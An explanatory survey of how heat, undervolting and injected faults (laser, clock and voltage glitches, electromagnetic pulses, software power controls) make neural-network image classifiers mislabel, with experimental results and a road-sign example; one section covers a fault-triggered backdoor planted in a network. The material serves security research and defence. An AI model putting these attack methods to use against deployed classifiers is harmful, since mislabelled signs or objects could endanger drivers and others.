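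For VGGNet, they also reduced the precision in steps from 8 bits to 4. The lower-precision versions lost more accuracy when the voltage was too low, so using fewer bits did not protect against late signals. This agrees with the simulations by Maras and colleagues.

Pruning, which removes weights that contribute little to the result, also made VGGNet more sensitive. The board crashed at 555 mV when running the pruned network, instead of 540 mV. If errors still began near 570 mV, the critical region was half as wide. Salami and colleagues call the added vulnerability from pruning and low precision slight, but it still matters for small devices, whose makers use both techniques to save memory and power.

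Lowering the memory's voltage instead damages the stored weights. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) describes a test on an older Xilinx board, the VC707, using a network that recognized handwritten digits and stored its weights in the FPGA's own memory. Below the safe voltage, bits in the weights flipped and accuracy dropped by more than 3%. The drop was far smaller than the collapse on the ZCU102, but the chips were different and recognizing digits is an easy task, so the two results don't show that memory tolerates low voltage better than arithmetic does.

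### Hotter boards made fewer errors

Salami and colleagues also varied the temperature from 34 to 52 °C by controlling the speed of the board's fan, and ran GoogleNet at different voltages across that range. Within the critical region, a hotter chip gave more correct labels at the same voltage. At 50 °C and 565 mV, GoogleNet lost almost no accuracy, although that voltage was below the average safe limit. The widths of the guardband and the critical region did not change noticeably with temperature.

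The undervolted device was more accurate when hotter, which contradicts the simple claim that heat causes misclassification. The likely reason is inverse temperature dependence, in which transistors at low voltage tend to switch faster when hot. Someone who blocked the device's vents would therefore have improved its accuracy. If the trend continues below 34 °C, chilling the device would reduce its accuracy.

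The test was too narrow to show how heat affects classifiers in general. It covered a range of 18 degrees, while NVIDIA rates the Jetson Orin NX for a range of 130, and it used only one of the five networks. Within the guardband, GoogleNet made no additional errors at any tested temperature, so the measurements don't show how a chip would perform if it ran at its rated voltage but became much hotter. Salami and colleagues expected a wider temperature range to change both the safe limit and the crash voltage.

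### Can mild faults make a classifier more robust?

Omidi and colleagues found that almost all the errors from their undervolted graphics card were tiny numerical ones. In August 2026, they suggested that such errors, if they occur throughout training, make a network harder to fool with adversarial examples, which would give undervolting a benefit besides saving power.

Researchers trained three networks (LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3) on handwritten digits and small photographs. They trained each network once at the card's normal 1.031 volts and once at the lowest voltage at which training reliably finished (0.806 or 0.837 volts), keeping the clock speed the same. They then attacked every network with a standard method that changes the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. The networks trained at low voltage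 labelled more pictures correctly at every limit where either version still labelled any correctly. The same was true when training also included altered pictures, a common defence against adversarial examples.

All the finished networks ran at normal voltage during these attacks, and Omidi and colleagues excluded fault injection from the threats they considered. Their results therefore don't show that a classifier becomes safer when someone undervolts it in use.

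The evidence for the training benefit is also incomplete. Omidi and colleagues argue that even such tiny errors can add up over the millions of steps in training. That is possible, but they do not report how many errors occurred during training or describe a comparison with software noise of the same size. They gave both versions of each network the same random starting values, but two such runs on a graphics card can still diverge because the card may add numbers in a different order each time. They describe no repeats with other starting values. The improvement appeared in all three networks and with both kinds of training, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three and the closest to networks in practical use.

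An earlier paper, *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), proposed lowering the voltage during inference so that random errors would disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen pixels. Omidi and colleagues count this among the defences that researchers typically tested by simulating faults in software. Such testing leaves open whether a real chip would produce helpful errors before harmful ones.

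The card's lowest stable voltage was up to 22% below normal, and at that voltage a trained network's labels had barely changed. The card seems to become unstable before the labels become noticeably wrong. A crude attacker would therefore have an even narrower range of voltages than on the FPGA in which to cause wrong labels while keeping the hardware stable.

### A lamp and a hot plate

Two older experiments did cause errors with heat, on ordinary chips and at much higher temperatures. Neither ran a neural network.

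In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) opened a desktop computer and shone a 50-watt lamp on its memory chips. Between 80 and 100 °C, the memory began to make isolated, random errors. They were attacking a Java virtual machine, which is supposed to keep an untrusted program away from the rest of the computer. They wrote a program that filled the memory with copies of a single address, arranged so that almost any flipped bit would let the program escape. They calculated a 71% chance that it would succeed before the computer crashed, and the results of about 15 trials were close to that. When they caused too many errors at once, the operating system often crashed and damaged its files on the disk so badly that they had to reinstall it.

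Random flips would often land in a classifier's weights too, but many would be harmless, whereas Govindavajhala and Appel designed their program to exploit nearly any flip. They also ran their experiment with the computer's case open. They acknowledged that a real attacker would have to heat a desktop computer from outside, and that a powerful processor would probably fail before the memory did.

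In *The Temperature Side Channel and Heating Fault Attacks*, Hutter and Schmidt (2013) heated an ATmega162, a small microcontroller rated for up to 125 °C, on a laboratory hot plate. As it heated up, the chip repeatedly performed a decryption with RSA, a widely used encryption method. It gave wrong results mostly between 152 and 158 °C and stopped responding above about 160 °C. In 70 minutes between 150 and 160 °C, it made 100 errors in roughly 6,500 decryptions, and 31 of those errors revealed the secret key. Other samples of the same chip failed at slightly different temperatures.

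Like the undervolted FPGA, the microcontroller kept working well beyond its rating, made errors within a narrow band, and then stopped. Holding a temperature within six degrees is hard, even on a hot plate. Hutter and Schmidt adjusted their hot plate by hand and connected the chip with bare wires because solder could have melted. In a complete device, the parts around the chip would get hot too. A Jetson module would shut itself off before it reached such temperatures, unless the attacker had first defeated its protection.

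These results are compatible with the fan experiment, in which Salami and colleagues stayed below 52 °C and faster switching was the main effect they could see. The lamp and the hot plate heated chips to temperatures at which other effects, such as leaking charge, can dominate. An attacker can also gain more from a single error in encryption than in road-sign recognition, because one wrong decryption can reveal the key for good, while one wrong label may last for only one camera frame.

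### Analog chips drift with every degree

Digital chips tolerate small disturbances because each signal only has to be recognizable as a 0 or a 1. Designers of analog accelerators give up this tolerance to save energy. These chips represent numbers as physical quantities, such as currents, and add them by letting the currents flow together. Since temperature changes those currents, a warmer chip calculates slightly different sums. There is no guardband within which the results stay the same, and the chip can keep running even when they are badly wrong.

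*Beyond Noise* (Summ, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports measurements of this effect on BrainScaleS-2, an analog research chip at Heidelberg University. The chip stores its weights digitally but multiplies using electric charge. The weight sets the strength of a current and the input sets how long it flows, so the resulting charge is the product of the two. Each output has a circuit, called a neuron, that collects the charge from its column of weights.

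They heated the chip with a heat gun from about 40 to 90 °C, let it cool, and took readings every ten seconds. Each reading compared the chip's results for 100 random multiplications of a matrix and a vector with the exact answers. They then separated the error into parts. The gain is a factor common to all outputs, which they calculated as

gain = median of (chip's output / exact output)

The remaining error of each output is

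error = chip's output − gain × exact output

The average of this error over the 100 multiplications is the neuron's systematic error, which repeats every time. The error's spread around that average is random noise.

In the stop-sign example, if heat reduces the gain by 20%, the logits of 6, 4 and 1 become 4.8, 3.2 and 0.8, and the label is still "stop". But if the neuron for "stop" also drifts down by 1 and the one for "speed limit" drifts up by 1, their logits become 3.8 and 4.2, and the label wrongly changes to "speed limit". Averaging several runs would reduce noise but wouldn't correct this drift.

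On the heated chip, the gain fell and the neurons drifted by different amounts and in different directions, so that one badly adjusted neuron even improved. Noise rose slightly relative to the signal, but most of the loss in quality came from the systematic errors.

Summ and colleagues then tested several remedies with a small network that recognized ten classes of spoken commands. One was calibration, in which software adjusts the chip's circuits until all neurons respond alike. They calibrated the chip at 40, 60 and 80 °C, and networks trained only in simulation were most accurate near the calibration temperature. Adding random noise during training made the networks less sensitive to temperature, and varying the amount of noise helped a little more.

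Networks that were also trained on the chip itself usually gave the best results. When calibrated at the upper end of the 40 to 90 °C range, such a network could stay accurate throughout it. However, accuracy fell quickly above the calibration temperature. A manufacturer that calibrated for normal conditions would therefore leave the device vulnerable to someone who could heat it further. All the measurements come from one chip, and each chip would need its own calibration.

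On other analog chips, heat changes the weights themselves. Rizzo, Strangio and colleagues built a chip that stores each weight as charge trapped in a transistor (*Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology*, 2024). The charge controls how much current flows, but in this type of circuit the current also depends exponentially on temperature. Warming the chip 30 degrees above the temperature at which it was programmed changed some weights by more than 75%.

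The researchers found that lowering the reading voltage affects the weights in the opposite way to warming, so they reduced it by 3 mV for each degree of warming. With this correction, the chip labeled 81.6% of pictures correctly at 10 °C, 83.1% at 30 °C and 83.0% at 60 °C. However, its task was easy, since it had to recognize digits from 1 to 8 in pictures of 4 by 4 pixels.

The correction also suggests how sensitive such a chip could be to voltage tampering. If 3 mV offsets one degree, an unwanted 90 mV change in the reading voltage would distort the weights about as much as 30 degrees of heating. By comparison, the ZCU102 lost no labels when its logic supply dropped by three times as much. An attacker would first have to get the 90 mV change past the analog chip's own voltage regulation, and Rizzo and colleagues did not test whether that is possible.

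For other analog designs, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) describes a speech classifier with built-in temperature compensation. Its simulated accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.1% at 70 °C. Cold can be a greater problem than heat. In *Alleviation of Temperature Variation Induced Accuracy Degradation* (2021), De, Le and colleagues modelled a network of ferroelectric transistors that read 96.4% of handwritten digits correctly. A version trained for 27 °C lost a significant part of its accuracy at −40 °C. They kept accuracy at 96.1% by allowing only two values for each weight and choosing a better reading voltage.

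### Resistive memory

Resistive memory (ReRAM) stores a weight as the electrical resistance of a tiny conducting thread. In a grid of these cells, input voltages drive currents through the resistances, and each column adds up its currents. *Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays* (Smagulova, Fouda and Eltawil, 2023) reviews how heat affects these grids. It cites work by Beigi and Memik in which warming the hardware from 27 to 127 °C reduced its accuracy by up to a factor of six.

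A cell used for plain storage only has to keep "on" distinguishable from "off", and one type of cell did this from −60 to 140 °C. A neural network needs more accurate stored values, because small errors in many cells add up in each column. Cells that hold values between fully on and fully off are the most sensitive, so storing 4 bits in a cell is riskier than storing 2. Heat also speeds up the lasting drift of stored values, so a chip may keep wrong weights after it cools, until someone reprograms it.

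Running the classifier also heats the chip. Smagulova and colleagues report temperature differences of up to 17 degrees between three networks running on the same design. They found that most designers of ReRAM accelerators had not accounted for sensitivity to temperature. The remedies they reviewed include training methods that allow for heat and moving important weights to cooler parts of the chip, with reported accuracy gains of up to 58%.

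### Which of these chips are in products

The digital chips in these experiments are commercial products. Xilinx sells the FPGA on the ZCU102, the graphics card is an NVIDIA RTX 3090, and Hutter and Schmidt describe the ATmega162's family as common in industrial controls and smart cards. BrainScaleS-2 is a research system, and Rizzo and colleagues built their chip as a demonstration. The trade publication WardsAuto reports that manufacturers produce analog computing chips only in extremely small volumes.

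Cars may later use analog processors too. Honda (2026) announced in February that it plans to develop a vehicle system-on-chip with Mythic, an American company that makes them. The partners expect to test the first prototypes in vehicles in the late 2020s or early 2030s and to begin production only after successful trials. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) adds that Mythic's next processors will use flash memory cells. Flash cells store trapped charge, as the cells in Rizzo's chip do, so that chip is probably the most similar of those described here. A chip for cars would need to correct for temperature over a much wider range than the 10 to 60 °C in Rizzo's test.

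## Experiments that disturb a classifier while it runs

A chip held at too low a voltage makes errors throughout its arithmetic, whereas a short, well-timed disturbance can affect a single step of one inference. Since 2018, researchers have tried such disturbances on running neural networks, using laser flashes, magnetic pulses (electromagnetic fault injection, or EMFI), and glitches in the clock or the supply voltage. Of the 17 entries for earlier work in the overview by Hommes and colleagues, six used a laser, five clock glitches, four EMFI, and one both a laser and EMFI. The only one that used voltage glitches, Etim and Szefer (2025), attacked a network that corrects readings from a quantum computer. Direct evidence about voltage glitches on picture classifiers is therefore scarcer than the general warnings suggest, and much of the evidence for this risk comes from clock glitches, which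 cause the same kind of timing violation.

### One skipped instruction

Breier and colleagues opened the package of an 8-bit microcontroller in 2018 and aimed a laser at the bare silicon while the chip computed activation functions, the simple functions that transform each neuron's sum. Besides ReLU and softmax, they tested two older S-shaped functions. Sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The formula for sigmoid is

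sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

To compute e^(−x), the program first reverses the sign of x. The laser made the processor skip that instruction, so it computed 1 / (1 + e^x), which equals 1 − sigmoid(x). A neuron that should have output 0.9 output 0.1, while an output of 0.5 would not have changed. The same skip in tanh reversed the sign of the output. With ReLU, a skipped jump made the output zero, and softmax gave no usable result.

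The chip ran a tiny network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Breier and colleagues describe the network as random, so its labels had no real meaning. They used a laser to inject one fault per activation function, timed by a signal that the chip sent when the function began. They report that labels changed but give no success rate. The laser worked only on a patch covering about 0.04% of the chip's surface.

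Their better-known result, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, comes from a simulation. They trained 24 digit classifiers with four hidden layers each, then used software to alter randomly chosen neurons in the last hidden layer in ways they had shown were possible with the laser. To change the label more than half the time, they had to alter at least half of that layer's neurons with sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters with ReLU. In the largest layer they tried, with 80 neurons, that means at least 40 or 60 faults during a single inference. ReLU probably needed more because many of its outputs are zero anyway. The laser experiments showed that skipping an instruction can corrupt a neuron, but nobody had delivered dozens of laser faults in one inference on the real chip, so the study only suggests that an attacker could defeat a trained classifier this way.

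Later laser experiments targeted the weights. Hommes and colleagues describe work by Dumont and others (2021 and 2023) in which a laser changed bits from 0 to 1 while a 32-bit microcontroller copied weights out of flash memory, and the altered weights caused wrong labels. A laser attack requires an opened chip package and specialised laboratory instruments, so it is more useful for finding the vulnerable steps in a classifier than for attacking deployed devices.

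### Stopping softmax after the first class

Softmax, which the laser team had found hard to attack, was the easiest target for clock glitches. The usual program loops over the classes to calculate a power of e for each one and add up the total, then divides each power by the total in a second loop. If a fault ends the first loop after one pass, only the first class has a value, and the total equals that value. The first class then gets a probability of 100% and every other class gets zero.

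If the program in the stop-sign example lists "speed limit" (logit 4) first, the shortened loop gives that class a probability of e⁴ / e⁴, or 100%, whatever the camera records. If "stop" comes first, the same attack gives the correct label. The attacker can't choose the result freely because it depends on the order of the classes.

Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022) carried out this attack with clock glitches on an 8-bit microcontroller. According to *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a preprint without peer review, they moved 98.6% of inputs into the first class. The preprint's own experiments used a 32-bit microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor and four networks that classify MNIST digits. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

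| Network | No attack | Clock glitch | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | 97.7 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| AlexNet | 99.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| InceptionNet | 99.1 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| ResNet | 99.0 | 9.3 | 10.4 |

About a tenth of the test digits are zeros, so an attacked network that answers "0" to everything is still right about 10% of the time. These accuracy figures are therefore close to the lowest the attack could produce. With the simple network, the clock glitch succeeded on 99.9% of the nonzero digits. The voltage glitch lowered accuracy almost as much, but with the simple network it also made the device stop responding much more often.

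The preprint also tests how far an attacker can steer the result. An attacker could narrow the range of wrong labels but not pick a specific one. A fault in the fourth pass leaves the first four classes intact and removes the rest, so a picture of a 7 is labelled as a digit from 0 to 3. This worked on every digit from 4 upwards with clock glitches, and 81.5% of the time with voltage glitches.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, repeated the softmax attack on the same type of chip, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also attacked networks that use sigmoid to make a single yes-or-no choice, such as telling cats from dogs, by skipping the sign reversal that the laser attack had targeted in 2018. This changed the output from y to 1 − y, and because sigmoid was the network's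 last step, it reversed the decision, so cats were labelled as dogs. They report that the attacks caused wrong labels "with a high probability". They knew the compiled program and chose which instruction to skip, but they generated the glitches outside the device and timed them by watching its power consumption.

These attacks only work on a device that uses softmax to choose its label. A designer can leave softmax out and pick the class with the highest logit, because the largest logit always gives the largest probability. This method, called argmax, also has a weakness.

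### Clock glitches on FPGA accelerators

FPGAs allow tests on faster hardware and larger networks. In 2020, Liu, Chang and two co-authors glitched the clock of an accelerator on a ZCU102, the type of board that Salami and colleagues undervolted that year. According to the 2024 preprint, the attack caused wrong labels for more than 98% of inputs in eight of nine networks. Ordoñez and Yang, in *Derailed* (2024), add that the attackers needed no knowledge of the network but had to disturb up to a tenth of the inference to reach that rate. They could not choose which wrong label the network gave.

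Ordoñez and Yang wanted more control with less disturbance. They ran three networks (InceptionV1, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2) that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using an AMD accelerator design on another FPGA board. A brief glitch did the most damage near the end of inference, in the layer that computes the logits, where it cut accuracy to between 10 and 20%. ReLU and pooling could remove errors from earlier layers, but errors in a logit directly affected the comparison between classes. In Etim and Szefer's much smaller network, early layers were the most vulnerable, so the weakest layer seems to depend on the design.

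The accelerator computes the logits in order, up to 16 classes at a time, so the timing of the glitch determined which block of classes it distorted. Some logits in the block went up and others went down, and a class whose logit rose far enough became the label. With 30,000 test pictures and 8-bit weights, the chosen block received 81% of the labels from InceptionV1, 93% from ResNet50 and 92% from MobileNetV2. Without an attack, 16 of 1,000 classes would receive about 1.6% of the labels.

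A block of 16 classes is a small share of 1,000, but a road-sign classifier may have only a few dozen classes. With 43, the same block would cover more than a third of them. The attacker would also need luck, because the useful wrong labels would have to be next to each other in the class order.

Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, attacked the argmax step of an MNIST digit classifier running on an FPGA. The argmax circuit goes through the logits one by one and keeps the highest so far. A single clock glitch during one of these comparisons made the circuit pass over a class the attackers had chosen, so the classifier output another class. They report a success rate of 80 to 87% and a fall in accuracy from 94.7% to between 7.7 and 14.7%. These ranges match exactly if the success rate is the number of percentage points lost. The lower accuracy presumably applies to images of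 the chosen class, since the other classes kept their labels.

Malik and colleagues call this the first successful targeted misclassification of such a network on an FPGA, although Ordoñez and Yang had steered labels into a chosen range a year earlier. Hommes and colleagues point out that "targeted" here means that the attacker chooses which class disappears but not what replaces it. That might be enough for a stop sign, because the classifier would skip "stop" and report the runner-up, "speed limit".

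All three FPGA attacks depended on unusual access. Ordoñez and Yang built their glitch circuit into the same FPGA as the accelerator, and the circuit used a signal from the accelerator to detect when an inference began. Their attack required control over the chip's configuration but no knowledge of the network. Hommes and colleagues similarly object that clock attacks on hardware accelerators assume that the attacker knows the hardware design and can alter the internal clock.

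### A fault that sets off a hidden reaction

In July 2026, Hommes and colleagues gained the most control over the label by planting a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger, in the network beforehand. The trigger is ordinarily a pattern in the picture, but theirs was one unusual value inside the network, of a kind that a fault could produce and normal pictures did not. They planted the backdoor either by training the network with that value present in a tenth of the examples or by editing the finished weights directly. The networks with a trained backdoor read about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, and those with edited weights read about 97%.

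The attack fails if the fault doesn't produce the right value or if that value doesn't trigger the backdoor, and the two steps were measured separately. On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with 8-bit networks, the right value triggered the backdoor every time. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the fault produced that value.

| Where the fault had to land | Pictures | EMFI | Voltage glitch |
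|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the input | MNIST | 34.3 | 32.2 |
| First convolutional layer | MNIST | 20.2 | 99.9 |
| Second convolutional layer | MNIST | 17.8 | 100.0 |
| One multiply instruction in the second layer | MNIST | 13.0 | not tested |
| Second convolutional layer | CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 100.0 |

A low success rate matters less if the attacker can repeat the attempt on the same picture. At 13% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%. In the experiment, 76% of first successes came within ten attempts. At 5.8% per attempt, the chance over ten attempts is about 45%. The near-perfect voltage results came from a board designed for glitch experiments, while the electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) tests used an ordinary development board with its smoothing capacitors in place.

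The same faults, a single wrong byte in the picture or in an early layer, did not change the labels produced by networks without the backdoor, which fits the masking effects of ReLU and pooling. The study is therefore strong evidence about an attacker who has tampered with both the model and the hardware, and fairly reassuring about single-byte faults in a healthy network. That reassurance does not extend to larger faults. Hommes and colleagues also observed corruption of many bytes at once, but set it aside because they wanted a trigger that was hard to notice.

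Two earlier studies of electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) did not require an altered model. Gaine and others (2023) used a single pulse to make a Cortex-M4 leave a convolution loop early, and also to corrupt individual values, which produced wrong labels. Goswami and others (2025) injected faults into permanent storage on an FPGA board and reduced accuracy by up to 40% when the faults affected sensitive layers.

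### Magnetic pulses on a commercial accelerator

Two teams attacked the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercially available USB stick with a vision chip. Its internal design is not public, so an attacker has to work with little knowledge of it. The chip they attacked also ran the network, unlike in the number-format study.

In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues trained a small MNIST network and ran it on the stick with only the plastic case removed. They fired bursts of pulses to cover the whole inference because they could not tell when each layer ran. Over ten million injections, most faults made the system fail. When they repeated a successful setting 100 times, 21% of the attempts gave a wrong label, 32% caused a system error and 47% had no effect.

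In some of the wrong results, a few values in the first fully connected layer jumped from about −2 to about 2,046, and the network gave a wrong digit 100% probability. In others, smaller errors spread through many activations. The undisturbed network recognized one picture of a 5 with 98% probability, but the disturbed network labeled it a 3 with only 34%. A system that rejects uncertain labels might catch low-confidence errors like this one, but not the errors made with full confidence.

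*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (May 2026), by Kučerák, Breier and Hou, covers larger networks, hit by one pulse at a time. They searched for sensitive spots on the chip, then fired 256 pulses at one of them for each network and timing, classifying 512 ImageNet photographs each time. They counted a result as a collapse if accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points and stayed down until the model was reloaded. The table shows how often each outcome occurred, in percent.

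| Network and time of pulse | No change | Small change in accuracy | Collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during inference | 57 | 0.4 | 24 | 19 |
| ResNet-50, during inference | 48 | 3 | 31 | 19 |
| VGG-11, during inference | 25 | 16 | 19 | 40 |
| ResNet-18, before inference | 68 | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| ResNet-50, before inference | 54 | 0 | 27 | 20 |
| VGG-11, before inference | 36 | 23 | 29 | 12 |

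After a collapse, the networks labelled between 1 and 5% of the photographs correctly, and the software raised no alarm. This is the silent error that matters most for safety, because one pulse disrupts the classification of every later picture. An attacker also does not need to time the pulse exactly. The pulse worked on an idle stick that had already loaded its model, so checking the weights during loading would have missed the damage.

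A device failure is easier to detect than a silent collapse, so an attacker wants the collapse to come first. If someone pulsed ResNet-50 during inference until one of them happened, and each attempt were independent, the collapse would come first about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for VGG-11.

The attackers could not control which labels the damaged network produced. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs of 22 collapses in ResNet-50. In 12, the network gave every picture the same label, which differed between collapses even though the pulse was identical. In the other 10, it still used around 350 different labels, most of them wrong. A car's software could easily detect that every object has the same label, but varied wrong labels look more like normal operation.

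The rates apply to a spot chosen because pulses worked well there. When Kučerák and colleagues fired pulses at 2,750 random positions before inference, only three caused a collapse. They tested only one stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses to measure how often it fails by itself. On each of two days, however, 64 pulses at another fixed setting produced ten collapses, and explicit reloading always restored normal accuracy. Both results make an unrelated malfunction unlikely.

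The evidence is thinner for object detectors, which also locate objects in an image. The abstract of a conference talk, ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), describes faults on an unnamed commercial accelerator that made it report nonexistent objects and miss real ones, both with high confidence, while the device kept running. The speakers used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to time the faults and ran thousands of trials, but the abstract gives no success rates. Phantom objects would be more troubling than missed ones for cars that remember signs, like those Wang and colleagues tested.

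### The attacks compared

The success rates below measure different things. Some count any wrong label, some count labels within a chosen group, and the rate for the backdoor attack applies to networks the attackers had altered.

| Study | Disturbance and device | Pictures | Result | What the attackers knew or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues (2018) | Laser, 8-bit microcontroller | None; random network | Labels changed, no rate given | Program code, timing signal |
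| Fukuda and co-authors (2022) | Clock glitch, 8-bit microcontroller | Still images | 98.6% moved to the first class | Which instruction to skip |
| *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) | Clock and voltage glitches, Cortex-M4 | MNIST | Accuracy down to 9–13% | Program code, choice of moment |
| Lee and colleagues (2025) | Clock glitch, Cortex-M4 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | First class always chosen, or decision reversed | Program code; timing from power use |
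| Liu, Chang and co-authors (2020) | Clock glitch, FPGA | Nine networks | Over 98% wrong in eight of nine | Clock, but not the network |
| Ordoñez and Yang (2024) | Clock glitch, FPGA | ImageNet | 81–93% moved into a chosen block | Chip configuration, but not the network |
| Malik and colleagues (2025) | Clock glitch, FPGA | MNIST | Chosen class skipped, 80–87% | Exact moment of the comparison |
| Hommes and colleagues (2026) | EMFI and voltage glitches, Cortex-M4 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Chosen label in 6–34% of EMFI attempts and 32–100% of voltage attempts | Altered network, program code, timing signal |
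| Bhasin and colleagues (2025) | EMFI, Intel stick | MNIST | 21% wrong labels | Network, but not how the chip runs it |
| Kučerák and colleagues (2026) | EMFI, Intel stick | ImageNet | 18–31% lasting collapses | Sensitive spot found in advance |

Attackers achieved the highest success rates when they controlled the clock, or when they had both the program and a board built for glitching. On the commercial stick, which they understood least, most pulses failed to produce a silent wrong label.

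### Would the attacks work on a car's processor?

A microcontroller carries out instructions one after another, so skipping a single instruction can end a loop that decides the label. A car's driving chip runs much faster and spreads its multiplications over thousands of circuits, so fewer single instructions have that much influence. Lee and colleagues caution that their clock glitches may not be very effective on general-purpose processors, whose structure and operating conditions differ. Large chips also usually generate their fast clock internally, so an attacker can't simply replace it with a faulty one.

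Parallel hardware can help the attacker too. On the accelerator that Ordoñez and Yang used, a disturbance in one clock tick could affect up to 4,096 intermediate results, far more than skipping one instruction on a microcontroller would. Even a highly parallel chip may compare the classes in sequence at the last step.

The objection that the tested networks are small is weaker than it was in 2018. According to the 2024 preprint, the softmax attack should work on any network, because softmax does the same thing in all of them. The preprint's four networks all read digits, but the attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, on an FPGA and on the Intel stick, show that networks of practical size can fail as well. None of these experiments tested a full driving system, with its several cameras, object tracking over time and supervising processors.

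Most of the attackers had also compiled the program themselves, or at least knew which step they wanted to hit. Breier and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker without this knowledge can measure power use or electromagnetic emissions to learn which activation function a chip is computing. They conceded that the weights are harder to find, and that an attacker without them would have to settle for random faults. Hommes and colleagues, whose attacker practises on an identical board, argue that the steps they attacked also exist on larger ARM processors, because every software network has to load, store and multiply numbers. That is a good reason to test those processors, but the team ran its attack only on Cortex-M4 chips.

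The timing signals are the most artificial part of the experiments. In most experiments, the target or the computer controlling it sent a signal just before the relevant step, which a car's processor would not do. Hommes and colleagues reply that the signal mainly shortens the search, and that the step is still vulnerable without it. Lee and colleagues had already avoided the signal on a microcontroller by recognizing a pattern in its power use. This method may be harder to apply to a driving chip, where many programs run at once and would blur the pattern.

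An attacker who only wants the classifier to fail can avoid much of this difficulty. Kučerák and colleagues triggered their pulses through ordinary software, with timing uncertain by milliseconds, and still caused lasting collapses, because the loaded model stays in memory and can be hit at any time. The objections about timing and known code are therefore strong for a targeted attack on a car but much weaker for a crude one. The main obstacles to a crude attack are reaching the chip and finding a sensitive spot before the device crashes too often.

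*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing vehicle-class hardware. It used electromagnetic fault injection on NVIDIA Jetson boards to disrupt language models and a robot arm, but did not test an image classifier or a vehicle.

### Heat alone

None of these attacks produced a wrong label with heat alone, and the overview by Hommes and colleagues lists no heat attack on a neural network. Kučerák and colleagues noticed that the chip in the Intel stick slowed its clock when warm and that the share of successful pulses then varied from trial to trial, so they kept the chip cool with a fan.

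It is still only inferred, from the lamp and hot-plate experiments, that someone could make a digital road-sign reader mislabel signs just by warming it. The closest result is the heat-gun test by Summ and colleagues, which used an analog research chip. The fan test by Salami and colleagues suggests that moderate heat would not have this effect.

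## Attacks that change voltage or heat through software

Most of the attackers described so far needed a wire, a coil or a laser at the device. Software can sometimes cause the same faults remotely through a chip's own power-saving controls. When two users share a chip, one may also draw enough current to lower the other's supply voltage, or produce enough heat to disturb the other's circuits. Researchers have measured wrong labels caused by changed power settings and by another user's current draw, but have only simulated those caused by another user's heat.

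### A fast clock with a low voltage

Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling lowers a chip's clock speed and voltage when it has little to do and raises both under a heavy workload, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. If software combines the fast clock with the low voltage, signals arrive too late. *Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) points out that both values can lie within their permitted ranges, so limiting each one separately does not prevent faults.

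Researchers first used these controls against encryption and against the protected areas where processors keep secrets. Qiu and colleagues list a 2017 attack that raised the clock speed of ARM processors, and attacks from 2019 and 2020 that lowered the voltage of ARM and Intel processors. In 2020, Sabbagh and others used voltage faults against encryption on an AMD graphics chip. Sabbagh's group also made an image classifier give wrong labels, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

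### Random and aimed faults on graphics chips

In the *Lightning* scenario, the victim rents a virtual machine on a shared server and runs a classifier on the server's graphics chip (GPU). The server's control software can't read the victim's memory, but it manages the GPU's voltage and clock. The attacker is therefore a dishonest operator or an intruder who has taken over the server, not another customer. Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on three NVIDIA consumer GPUs in ordinary computers, using software containers in place of customers' virtual machines.

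Random faults lowered the accuracy of four networks by only about 2 to 7 percentage points, which fits Omidi and colleagues' finding that a trained network gave nearly the same labels on an undervolted GPU. Qiu and colleagues then calculated which activations would do the most damage if one of their bits flipped, and aimed ten faults per inference at the moments when the GPU computed those activations. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on one of the GPUs, the GeForce GTX 1650.

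| Network and pictures | No faults | Random faults | Aimed faults, picture known | Aimed faults, picture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98 | 94 | 20 | 26 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 99 | 97 | 26 | 34 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 98 | 94 | 31 | 36 |
| MobileNet, faces | 99 | 92 | 26 | 36 |

Across all three GPUs, aimed faults reduced average accuracy to 30.8% when the attackers prepared for a specific picture and to 37.2% when they did not. The attack worked almost as well without that preparation, which matters for cameras because an attacker rarely knows what the next frame will show.

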